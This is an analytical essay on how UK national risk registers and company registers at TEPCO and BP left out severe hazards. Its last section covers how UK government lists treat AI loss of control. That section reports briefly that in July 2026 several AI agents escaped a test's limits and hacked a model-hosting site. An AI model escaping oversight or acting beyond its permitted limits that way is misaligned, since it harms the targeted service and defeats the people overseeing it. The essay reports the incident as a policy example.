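In evidence to the House of Lords, Hilton gave the threshold as "1 in 100,000 year scenarios". The internal method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry confirms the number but is inconsistent about the period. The table of criteria requires evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance "in the next year", but further down the same page the period is "over the next one to two years". If the period is two years, a hazard needs only half the annual likelihood to qualify.

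The page also wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The correct figure is 0.001%, so anyone using the percentage would have included hazards up to a hundred times less likely than the intended cut-off.

The cut-off is too low to explain either of the omissions described so far. The Department for Transport estimates the chance of an ash plume over northern Europe at about 2.2% each year, more than 2,000 times the cut-off. The health department put the chance of its coronavirus scenario at 1 in 200 or more over five years.

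The cut-off matters for rarer and much worse events. Hilton argued that some of these could kill millions of people in the UK and would be fairly cheap to prepare for, but the cut-off does not account for the number of deaths or the cost of preparation. A hazard that would kill a million people and has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year falls below the cut-off, although its expected loss (the chance multiplied by the deaths) is 25 deaths over five years. A listed risk with the lowest score for deaths would kill at most eight people if it happened.

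Officials also apply a second cut-off, which has no number, to exclude versions of a risk that are too unlikely for the reasonable worst-case scenario. Hilton found it unclear how they decide which versions to exclude. The worst case for influenza, for example, was the one "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". The 2020 register's scenario for a financial crisis appeared to be 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than other government estimates. If Hilton is right, some of these scenarios reflect what the government is willing to prepare for as well as what could happen.

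Whether a hazard passes the likelihood cut-off also depends on how narrowly assessors write its scenarios. An assessor could split a hazard with a 1 in 20,000 chance into ten versions, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance, and all ten would fall below the cut-off. The 2019 method offers some protection against this because owners are asked for generic scenarios. But the Royal Academy of Engineering found that concentrating on a single scenario can obscure the combined risk of all its variations.

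### When estimates span a factor of ten

A cut-off works well when people can measure the quantity it applies to. The House of Lords committee found that estimates of likelihood can span a factor of ten or more, particularly for attacks, for which there are few useful statistics.

Suppose specialists think a hazard's annual chance could be 1 in 20,000, 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 2 million, and have no reason to prefer any of the three. The middle estimate is half the cut-off, so an official who relies on it leaves the hazard out. But the average of the three is about 1 in 54,000, nearly twice the cut-off, and about 90% of that average comes from the highest estimate. The average is the better figure because it gives the overall chance of the event when nobody knows which estimate is right. In a case like this, the middle estimate falls further below the average as the specialists' uncertainty grows.

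The method also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the hazard included, since there "must be evidence" that the chance is high enough. But historical records can't show whether something happens once in 100,000 years or once in a million, so the number has to come from a model or somebody's judgement. Hilton complained that the threshold makes assessors exclude risks based on "extremely speculative estimates", and said that good practice in the private sector is to put little weight on such figures.

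A risk list has to stop somewhere, but officials keep track of some of the hazards they leave off. In 2015, the classified assessment covered about 80 types of emergency, and a reserve list held about 40 more, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015). Those 40 did not meet the legal definition of an emergency, but experts thought they might later. A reserve list like this is a sensible place for hazards of unknown likelihood, provided that someone reviews it.

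### From twenty years to two

The government has changed its horizon several times. The National Security Risk Assessment behind the 2010 security strategy looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. That assessment built on the older classified assessment of civil emergencies, which in 2015 covered five years. By September 2019, the classified assessment covered "the next two years", according to a ministerial answer reproduced in StreetGuide's *Emergencies* (2019). Hilton reported that much of the longer-term thinking had also disappeared.

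Roger Hargreaves, who headed the Cabinet Office team behind the assessment, gave the Lords committee the official reason: "The shorter the timeframe, the more nuanced a story we can construct". Over longer periods, he said, officials are less certain how a risk will develop.

Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," he told the committee. Another witness, Carina Fearnley, said the two-year limit hid several hazards the country needed to prepare for.

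Hargreaves had a good point about attacks, because a hostile group can change its plans or acquire a new weapon within months. The argument is much weaker for volcanoes, because if eruptions happen at a steady average rate, officials who know the chance of one over two years can calculate it over five or fifteen.

Some witnesses worried instead that two years is too long for technologies that change quickly. That is a reason to update the assessment more often, and officials can revise their estimates every year while still looking 15 years ahead.

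### What the horizon does to a score

If a hazard has the same chance *p* every year, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This table applies the formula to three hazards and scores the results with the likelihood bands in the UK government's 2026 guide. The first two are invented, and the third is the ash plume.

| Chance each year | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 15 years |
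|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | just under 0.2% (band 1) | 0.5% (band 2) | 1.5% (band 3) |
| 0.5% | just under 1.0% (band 2) | 2.5% (band 3) | 7.2% (band 4) |
| 2.2% | 4.4% (band 3) | 11% (band 4) | 28% (band 5) |

Each hazard goes up two likelihood bands as the horizon lengthens, although the hazard itself hasn't changed. The ash plume gets a middle score over two years and the highest score over fifteen.

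For steady hazards like these, a longer horizon mostly raises the scores together without changing their order. It matters more for a hazard that is growing. Suppose something can't happen for the next two years but after that has a 2% chance each year. Over two years its chance is zero, so it doesn't get onto the register. Over five years its chance is about 6%, which puts it in the second-highest band, and over fifteen it is 23%. Hilton gives disinformation as a real example. It entered the public register in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G equipment.

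The horizon also affects what anyone can do about a risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a short horizon may not leave enough time to build long-term protection, and that looking too far ahead can make it unclear who is responsible for acting.

Official sources give different periods for the 2019 likelihood scores. According to the Academy, officials used a two-year period to decide whether to list a risk but scored its likelihood over one year. The Lords committee described the score as covering two years. The matrix in the 2020 public register is labelled "in the next year", which supports the Academy's account, but the health department's 2018 template used two years.

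### Where the matrix gets the order wrong

Suppose one hazard has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing a million. Their expected losses are 200 and 1,000 deaths. On deaths alone, both score 5 for impact. But the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1, so the first ranks higher even though its expected loss is a fifth as large.

This error comes from the cap on the impact scale. Both scales rise in roughly fivefold steps, so adding a hazard's two scores gives a rough guide to its expected loss. If the impact scale continued past 5, a million deaths would score 9. The totals would then be 9 for the first hazard and 10 for the second, which is the right order. Multiplying the scores would still rank them wrongly, with 20 for the first and 9 for the second.

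The bands cause smaller errors even without the cap. A 6% chance of 210 deaths ranks above a 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths, although the expected loss from the second is almost four times as large. The two have the same impact score, and the first is just inside a higher likelihood band.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more severe hazards tend to be less likely, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. Hazards on national registers often follow this pattern, since disasters that kill thousands are rarer than accidents that kill ten. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel went further in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013), arguing that the faults are inherent in the design and that organisations should switch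 to ordinary decision analysis.

This criticism has decent replies. E. S. Levine argued in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) that logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value, avoid many of the problems, and the UK's scales are roughly logarithmic. Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, accepted that weighing severity against likelihood is "a valuable strategic heuristic", but concluded that the British assessment would remain flawed until the government dealt with nine limitations.

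Another reply is that the matrix is only a first sort. Under the 2019 method, planners are to judge case by case whether a severe but less likely risk needs its own plan. The million-death hazard could then get one, if planners use that discretion. Vallance told the Lords committee that decision makers shouldn't use the matrix alone to decide how much attention a risk deserves. This is sound advice, but it's awkward because the government uses the matrix to set priorities.

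The impact score can be misleading even before anyone plots it. In 2015 it was the average of five scores, so a scenario with 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else scored 1.8 overall. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that averaging across different kinds of harm wasn't meaningful. The 2026 guide gives no formula, but it describes the score as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests officials no longer take a plain average.

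### What the two reviews recommended

The Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's review in January 2021, while the Lords inquiry was under way. The review's questions, listed in the Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review*, included whether to assess pandemic influenza alone or several kinds of pandemic. Officials were therefore questioning the single scenario before either the review or the inquiry reported.

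The Academy consulted more than 130 people who worked with the assessment and made 13 recommendations. It wanted a range of scenarios for each risk, and it wanted likelihood to stop being the main basis for setting priorities because officials can't estimate every risk's likelihood with much confidence. It said the timescale should depend on how fast each risk changes, which is slower for floods than for cyber risks, for instance, and it didn't choose a new horizon.

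A less prominent suggestion was for each assessment to show what had changed since the last one, to leave an audit trail. If officials had done this in 2009, the MPs who investigated the ash crisis might have found out why the aviation entry had disappeared.

The Lords committee found that a two-year horizon led officials to underrate unlikely hazards. It recommended a five-year horizon, with a fresh assessment every year, and a separate 15-year assessment for unlikely hazards, chronic risks, risks whose timing is hard to predict and the most significant risks. It also asked for a second matrix that plots impact against the country's vulnerability.

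The committee thought the assessment was already too long to be useful, but it also asked for more scenarios and for examples of one emergency setting off another. To reconcile these aims, it proposed organising the document around consequences that many emergencies share, with a short list of risks that need special plans. That would probably make a better planning document, but fewer hazards would appear in it by name.

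### What changed from 2022

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the government agreed to assess risks over up to five years "where appropriate". It kept the two-year horizon for attacks, arguing that uncertainty becomes "unacceptably high" beyond that. It also promised to update risks continuously and to add scenarios where they would reduce uncertainty and call for a different response.

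The government didn't mention the 15-year assessment in its answer on the assessment method. Elsewhere in the reply, it promised a study of how long-term trends, such as an ageing population, could affect existing risks or create new ones. The study could help, but it wouldn't necessarily give each hazard a score and an owner.

Officials first used the new horizon in the classified assessment completed in 2022, and then in the 2023 public register. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that officials can assess non-malicious risks "with confidence" over five years. For natural hazards and accidents, the government had therefore dropped the argument that Hargreaves made to the Lords. Officials also took chronic risks out of the assessment and, as a lesson from Covid-19, added a measure of how far an emergency would stop the government from delivering services.

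The likelihood bands in the 2020 register match those in the 2026 guide, with the lowest covering anything under 1 in 500 (0.2%). But a steady, fairly rare hazard is about five times as likely to happen in five years as in one, and each band starts at five times the level of the one below. The change to a five-year horizon therefore moved such a hazard up by about a whole band if the 2020 scores covered one year, or by a little over half a band if they covered two. This makes a higher likelihood score in 2023 than in 2020 weak evidence that a hazard had become more dangerous.

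The reform also made it harder to compare attacks with accidents and natural hazards. An attack with a 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years and goes in band 3, while a flood with the same annual chance has a 9.6% chance over five years and goes in band 4. In 2015 the government plotted the two kinds of risk on separate matrices because their likelihood scales weren't directly comparable. It now plots them on one, and the Cabinet Office says the shared scale allows "like-for-like comparison". Vallance had already warned the Lords committee that calculating the two kinds of likelihood differently could skew planning and funding. The reform may have made that problem worse, although it fixed another he had raised.

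### What the reforms left alone

The main chart is still a grid of likelihood against impact, despite the Academy's advice to give likelihood less weight. The lowest likelihood band is still very wide. If the old cut-off still applies, the band runs from 1 in 500 over five years down to about 1 in 20,000, and hazards at either end get the same likelihood score. If the cut-off has been removed, the band has no lower limit.

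Officials give each score a confidence rating and draw lines on the matrix to show the uncertainty. This helps readers judge a hazard in the register, but not one that officials rejected on a shaky estimate, because a rejected hazard has no entry.

Five years is still short for a hazard that is only beginning to develop. A hazard that specialists expect to become possible in six years falls outside the five-year assessment, however much harm it could do, unless officials class it as a chronic risk.

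## Company registers and the hazards TEPCO and BP left out

Companies leave hazards off their registers in much the same ways as governments do. In 2008, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had a calculation showing that a tsunami almost three times as high as the plant's defences could reach it. TEPCO asked an engineering society for more study, and still hadn't raised the defences when a tsunami wrecked the plant in March 2011. BP lost control of its Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Its register for the well mentioned well control, but the team had scored the risk as a loss of $1 million to $3 million.

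### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

A nuclear plant's closest equivalent to a register entry for tsunamis is its design height, the highest water level it must withstand. When TEPCO ordered the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, it set the design height at 3.122 metres, based on the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants. TEPCO applied it, raised the design height to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, moved pumps higher and made buildings watertight.

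Five months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast. It concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the trench, including the sea off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

The government's inquiry into the accident asked seismologists what they had believed before 2011 and found that opinion had been split (Cabinet Secretariat, *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the final report). Some agreed with the evaluation that a magnitude 8 earthquake was possible anywhere along that stretch, while others expected one only in particular areas. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired the national committee on earthquake prediction, argued that the historical record was too short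 to rule out Fukushima.

Shimazaki had a good point, because estimates for Fukushima relied on about four centuries of records. If an earthquake strikes once every 1,000 years on average, there is about a two-in-three chance that 400 years of records won't contain one.

TEPCO also estimated the likelihood of a tsunami higher than the plant's design height. It used results from a method the engineering society was developing, which gave some weight to both opinions. TEPCO's estimate was around 1 in 10,000 per year, and the company concluded that the risk was not high. That likelihood is ten times the cut-off in the UK's 2019 method, so such a hazard could have entered the UK's assessment, although with the lowest likelihood score.

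TEPCO's estimate now looks too low. In November 2011, a revised government evaluation put the average interval between earthquakes of the type that had just happened at about 600 years, which makes them roughly 17 times as frequent as TEPCO had estimated for the tsunami. The revision came after the earthquake, so it isn't a fair test of TEPCO's judgement. But it shows how wrong a single figure can be when specialists disagree about what is possible.

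### Why the national disaster plan left it out

Like TEPCO, the Central Disaster Management Council set the 2002 evaluation aside. The council decides what earthquakes Japan's public bodies must plan for, and it convened a panel that met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006. Its staff proposed covering only the zones where large earthquakes had happened before. Many panel members objected, and some cited the 2002 evaluation.

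The staff agreed to reconsider. A working group then modelled the tsunami from one of the disputed areas but excluded earthquakes of that kind because "there is no sufficient scientific knowledge about the possibility of its occurrence". The panel's final report covered only earthquakes like those on record.

The staff explained that once an earthquake is on the list, the law requires plans for it, so they needed strong grounds for imposing that work. They wanted a fault model, which specifies the part of the fault that moves and lets engineers calculate the resulting wave. The evaluation gave a likelihood but no fault model. This standard is hard to meet for an earthquake without a precedent, because past earthquakes are the main source of data for a model. An AI developer that tracks only the capabilities it can measure has a similar problem with new capabilities.

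Nuclear regulators also left hazards out. Since 1992, Japan's measures against severe accidents had covered only failures that begin inside a plant. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired a government committee on nuclear safety goals from 2001 to 2004, told the inquiry that "there was no discussion about tsunami". He agreed that methods for assessing earthquake risk were already good enough to use, and said he had intended to add external hazards at the second round of safety reviews, ten years after the first. But when the regulator made those reviews compulsory in 2003, it stopped collecting risk assessments as part of them, so the reviews no longer covered the subject Kondo had postponed.

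### How a request for evidence became a delay

In September 2006 the authorities revised the guide for earthquake safety at nuclear plants, added tsunamis to it, and told companies to check their existing plants. TEPCO's own chronology shows that it submitted an interim report in March 2008 and left tsunamis for the final one. It submitted further interim reports in April and June 2009 and again left tsunamis for the final report.

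Meanwhile, a TEPCO subsidiary had calculated what the earthquake in the 2002 evaluation would do to the plant. Since nobody had a fault model for Fukushima, the analysis borrowed the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which had struck further north. The maximum height came out at 15.7 metres, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). (When JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) credits a similar height to the 2002 evaluation itself, it runs the two documents together.)

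In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. TEPCO defended the decision after the accident. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman called the calculation a trial run made "by assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO also had a draft paper on the ninth-century Jogan tsunami, but said its author thought more surveys were needed before applying the results to Fukushima.

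Asking the society was reasonable, since it had written the method that Japanese nuclear plants used. The problem was that TEPCO did nothing at the plant in the meantime, according to Japan Press Weekly, a publication linked to the Japanese Communist Party. TEPCO went on using 5.7 metres, a figure that left out the possibility the society was supposed to be studying.

The study was also unlikely to produce a quick answer. Seismologists had disagreed about the 2002 evaluation for six years, and settling the disagreement depended partly on slow work such as finding and dating the sand that old tsunamis had left inland. As long as TEPCO's managers waited for better evidence before acting, the old defences stayed in place. They could have set a date for a decision or taken a few precautions in the meantime.

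TEPCO could have taken some precautions without knowing a tsunami's exact height or settling the argument about the Japan Trench. It knew how to raise pumps and make buildings watertight because it had done both in 2002. Shareholders later argued that it should have put an emergency power source on higher ground, though this would have cost money.

TEPCO gave the regulator the results of the 2008 calculation on 7 March 2011, about 32 months after Muto's decision. On 3 March, the company had asked the education and science ministry to change the draft of the revised long-term evaluation. It wanted the text to describe the source of the Jogan earthquake as unidentified, and it thought the wording made such earthquakes sound frequent. Officials agreed to consider clearer wording, but the evaluation was still a draft when the disaster happened.

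On 11 March a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent waves more than 15 metres above the reference sea level into the plant, according to the Investigation Committee. The height was close to the 2008 result partly by luck, because the 2002 evaluation had described a magnitude 8 earthquake and seismologists generally hadn't expected a magnitude 9 there. Some now think two kinds of tsunami that they had always studied separately happened at once.

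### What the courts decided

TEPCO argued in its defence that the evidence had been too weak to require action. Over the years, Japanese courts have reached different conclusions about versions of this argument.

| Date | Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal trial of three executives | Acquitted |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Claims against the state | State not liable |
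| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' suit against executives | Four ordered to pay 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal appeal | Two acquittals final; third defendant had died |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders' suit | Award overturned |

The criminal courts accepted the defence at every level. In 2019 the judges doubted that the 2002 evaluation could be "considered objectively reliable", according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *News Watch*. The center, which campaigns against nuclear power, objects that the court ignored evidence about protective measures, which it says employees had requested and TEPCO's executive committee had approved before the defendants delayed and rejected them. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that nobody could have foreseen a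 tsunami of that size, Newsday reported. The decision ended the only criminal trial over the accident, according to Arab News Japan (2025).

The shareholders did better at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability", because leading researchers had compiled it, and took a similar view of the 2008 calculation. The court held that a nuclear operator must prevent an accident even when the possibility is remote. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex-Tepco execs over Fukushima disaster* reports the court's view that the executives could have prevented the disaster with due care.

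Yoichiro Hamabe, who supports that ruling, says in the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the court faulted the directors for delay, since they had delegated further evaluation and put off action for at least two years.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025. The 42 shareholders had sought more than 23 trillion yen on the company's behalf, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The executives had argued that the danger was unpredictable and the studies weren't credible. The court held that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). Hamabe was unsure how the Supreme Court would rule on civil liability.

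The Supreme Court's 2022 decision on the state's liability makes it hard for TEPCO to dismiss the 15.7-metre figure as a mere trial run. The claimants had to show both that the evaluation was reliable and that the government could have prevented the accident by making TEPCO act on it. The court cleared the state, but according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, it also found that the tsunami calculation based on the evaluation was reasonable.

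On balance, the rulings favour the executives. But the courts were deciding whether individuals were guilty of a crime or liable for trillions of yen, which requires stronger evidence than adding a hazard to a register. Registers exist partly to record hazards that may never happen. TEPCO's managers may have had no legal duty to rebuild the defences by 2011, but they had enough evidence in 2008 to record the hazard as unresolved and decide how to protect the plant in the meantime.

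### What the Macondo register scored

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing from Transocean. Eleven people died and 17 were injured. Such an uncontrolled release, called a blowout, is among the best-known dangers in drilling.

Three US investigations looked at the well's risk register. A panel from the offshore regulator, now called BSEE, found that the register was a spreadsheet listing 23 risks and the people assigned to deal with them. The team could file each risk under one of eight kinds of impact, including health and safety, the environment and reputation, but it used only cost, production and schedule. It filed a well control problem under cost.

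The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) gives a slightly different account, in which the register covered only time and cost and "did not include safety as an element". If that is right, BP needed a better form. But a third investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), also found that safety was an available category. It is therefore more likely that the engineers left that category empty, in which case a better form wouldn't have helped much.

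According to the Chemical Safety Board, the team rated the impact of the well-control risk "medium", or $1 million to $3 million, by comparison with events its members had experienced. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig, so that amount would pay for two to six days' delay. The team was scoring the loss of the drilled hole, presumably from stuck pipe or drilling fluid leaking into the rock, rather than a blowout. The register also listed uncertainty about pressure in the rock, which can let oil and gas into the well, but the team assumed the crew could control it.

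As with coronaviruses in the UK, the hazard was on the register, but the assessors had scored a version in which the safeguards worked.

Because the team had scored the well control risk as medium, BP's rules called for further measures only "where cost beneficial", and the team accepted the risk without proposing any. It had counted only financial losses and expected them to be small, so by its estimate a safety measure could save little.

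The register covered ordinary drilling problems better. Stuck pipe and lost drilling fluid both delayed the well. By the time it blew out, it was at least 38 days late and had cost more than $142 million, against a planned $96 million. BP had designed the process for problems like these. The 2001 drilling manual behind the register defined risks as events that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". BP had a newer standard that focused on health, safety and the environment, but the Gulf of Mexico business wasn't due to adopt it until June 2010.

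### The blowout was on another list

Other parts of BP took blowouts seriously. The company had decided that its usual methods didn't handle rare, severe accidents well, so in June 2008 it issued a separate procedure for them that covered blowouts. In January 2010 it named loss of well control as one of the two highest risks of this kind in its Gulf of Mexico drilling and put the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk group.

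But BP never carried out the detailed study that the procedure required for the Deepwater Horizon or any other contracted rig. The regional assessment correctly identified blowouts as a hazard, but the action plans for preventing them applied only to rigs BP owned. BP owned only one rig in the Gulf, so the plans left out most of the rigs exposed to the hazard.

Split ownership made this easier to miss. BP and Transocean had separate safety systems, which they linked with a five-page document mostly about personal safety, such as protection from falls. Transocean had its own information about well control, including a 2009 review that called gas surging up the pipe between the well and the rig "the biggest concern" and counted six such events in the previous year. The Chemical Safety Board thought the two companies could have used these findings in a joint study to improve planning and training.

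In January 2010, a draft BP plan for managing drilling risks in the Gulf also warned that in many cases "major hazard and accident risks are not included in register". According to the Chemical Safety Board, the team completed the Macondo register later that month and didn't revise it in response to the warning. This seems to conflict with the BSEE panel's finding that the team did no risk analysis with the register after 20 June 2009. BP had foreseen blowouts before either date, because its 2008 procedure described them.

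A proper entry might not have prevented the accident. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, almost every decision that may have contributed to the blowout came after drilling began. By then BP no longer required outside review of the team's choices, and there was no sign that anyone was still using the register. An entry for a blowout could have led the engineers to check the well's safeguards at the design stage, but it could have influenced the decisions of April 2010 only if someone had reopened the register while the crew was drilling.

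They had a reason to reopen it on 8 March, six weeks before the disaster, when oil or gas entered the well and the crew took 35 to 40 minutes to respond. BP's rules required a report in its incident system, but the company didn't file one. One of BP's supervisors on the rig said afterwards that he hadn't known about the requirement.

### Reviews of company failures

Two companies are too few to say how common these failures are. Cass Business School's *Roads to Ruin* (2011), a larger study commissioned by the British risk managers' association Airmic, covers major corporate crises of the previous decade. Its 18 case studies examine 23 companies, which had more than $6 trillion in assets before their crises, according to FM Magazine's *Understanding the causes of corporate failure*. Airmic's *Roads To Ruin* (2011) lists BP, Enron, Northern Rock and Railtrack among the companies, several of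 which did not survive.

For each case, the researchers examined what had happened and why, how managers had responded, the consequences, and the lessons for other companies, as Alan Punter explained in a talk to insurers (Punter (2015), in *Roads to Ruin*). They studied whole companies, so their results apply only indirectly to keeping a register.

*Roads to Ruin* identified seven underlying types of risk that boards overlook or choose to ignore, according to Post's *Airmic 2011* (2011). It also concluded that boards have a large "blind spot", especially chairmen and non-executive directors, who don't help run the company. One reason was that bad news didn't reach them. Finyear's *Information glass ceiling keeps non-execs in the dark* describes an invisible barrier between the people who know about a risk and the directors who could act on it. Reputability's *"Roads to Ruin" is published*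 (2011) also cites weak board skills and poor leadership on the company's ethos.

These findings are plausible, but the method can't establish them firmly. Every company in the sample had already suffered a crisis, so there is no comparison group to show whether companies that stayed out of trouble had better-informed boards or were just luckier. Airmic's members also stand to gain from the advice that boards should listen more to risk managers. That is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

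*Predictably vulnerable*, a later article by Fitzsimmons and Atkins of the Cass team, doesn't provide that independence. Writing in 2017, they ask why apparently sound companies fail despite large and diligent risk departments, and they trace their conclusions to *Roads to Ruin* and the collaborations that followed it.

The idea of a barrier fits BP fairly well, since the March incident never entered the system meant to pass it on. It fits TEPCO less well, because the tsunami calculation reached Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, in time for him to decide what to do about it in July 2008. Faster reporting would have given him the same disputed figure a little sooner.

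## AI loss of control in the UK government's registers

The UK government keeps at least three lists that could include the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system. The only one known to include it is an internal register that ministers once promised to publish. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include the hazard, and the minister did not say whether it would.

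The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm. In one small example, in July 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister about the incident in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

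### How AI became a chronic risk

The 2020 register probably had no entry for AI, since Tech Monitor reported in August 2023 that the technology was appearing in the register for the first time. By then the government had taken chronic risks out of the scored list, so it listed AI as a chronic risk without ever having scored it, unlike serious and organised crime, which had a scored entry before officials moved it.

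The Chronic Risks Analysis, which the Cabinet Office wrote with the Government Office for Science, gave AI a fuller treatment in July 2025. One of its 26 risks is "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It covers harms including biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and higher energy use. It also links AI to two kinds of acute risk, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

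Almost every harm in the entry comes from people misusing AI or from its ordinary effects on work and society. Officials noted that AI could outpace safety measures but didn't describe what might happen if it did, and the entry never mentions loss of control. Under longer-term uncertainties, they discussed jobs and an arms race between countries.

Officials must have known about the hazard. According to the House of Lords Library, both the present government and earlier ones have acknowledged it, and the last Conservative government left office a year before the analysis came out. Officials also didn't need to finish analysing a hazard before listing it. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, is one of the 26 risks, but instead of its own analysis it has a footnote stating that the work is under review. Officials could have listed loss of control with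 a similar footnote.

### The department's AI risk register

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up a team, the Central AI Risk Function, in autumn 2023 and introduced an AI risk register the same year. In February 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti told an MP that the register lists individual risks with their likelihood and impact (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He said the government had committed to publishing the register and would start a call for evidence on its contents from the spring.

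The department gave no number when asked in a follow-up question how many risks the register contained. It repeated that publication would "commence from Spring 2024", according to Parallel Parliament.

After the general election in July, an MP asked in September whether the new government planned to introduce an AI risk register, and a minister replied that one had existed since 2023, according to Parallel Parliament. A member of the House of Lords asked a similar question in December. Lord Vallance, now a minister, had criticised the national assessment's two-year horizon when he was chief scientific adviser. He confirmed that the register existed and said the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public", according to Parallel Parliament. That seems to be the last official statement on publication, and no public copy appears to exist.

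The government hasn't said who may read the register. The Central AI Risk Function identifies an owner for each risk and works with the relevant departments, agencies and regulators, so officials in those bodies presumably see at least the entries that concern them. The ministers didn't mention access for Parliament, local emergency planners or AI companies in any of their answers.

It isn't clear which department holds the register now. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sat in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister's long statement to Parliament that month about AI risks, doesn't mention the register.

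### The answer of 25 February 2026

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the government keeps all the risks in the register under review so that it has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. The 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and the Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it. He added that DSIT's register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios.

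Mohamed had asked specifically about loss of control, but most of Jarvis's reply was about AI in general. Jarvis gave no reason for treating loss of control in particular as a chronic risk. The 2025 register he cited mentions AI only by name, and the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis omits loss of control. The third document includes it but isn't available.

The answer did show that someone in government had already written loss-of-control scenarios. Hazards sometimes stay off the national register because nobody can turn them into a scenario, but that can't be the main obstacle here.

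It is harder to say what those scenarios contain. On 5 March, Narayan answered another question, about how DSIT defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan replied that many experts took the possibility seriously, and described research at the government's AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. According to Parallel Parliament, the answer contained no definition. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has complained that policymakers everywhere have to act without an "actionable, shared understanding" of the term.

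Without a shared definition, two departments could each believe the other had covered the hazard. For example, DSIT might have written about an AI system that slowly becomes impossible to replace, while the Cabinet Office assumed DSIT had planned for one that attacks a power grid.

### What the July 2026 register did

The July 2026 register contains 95 risks, counting linked scenarios, and seven of them were new. The UK government's guide lists the seven as cyber attacks on water infrastructure, cyber attacks on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, "digital resilience failure", interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also mentions a cyber attack on police systems, which may be the criminal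 justice entry under another name.

None of the seven is about AI itself. The 2025 edition listed AI only as a chronic risk, so the 2026 edition probably has no scored AI entry either, unless officials rewrote an existing entry. The guide still calls AI a chronic risk.

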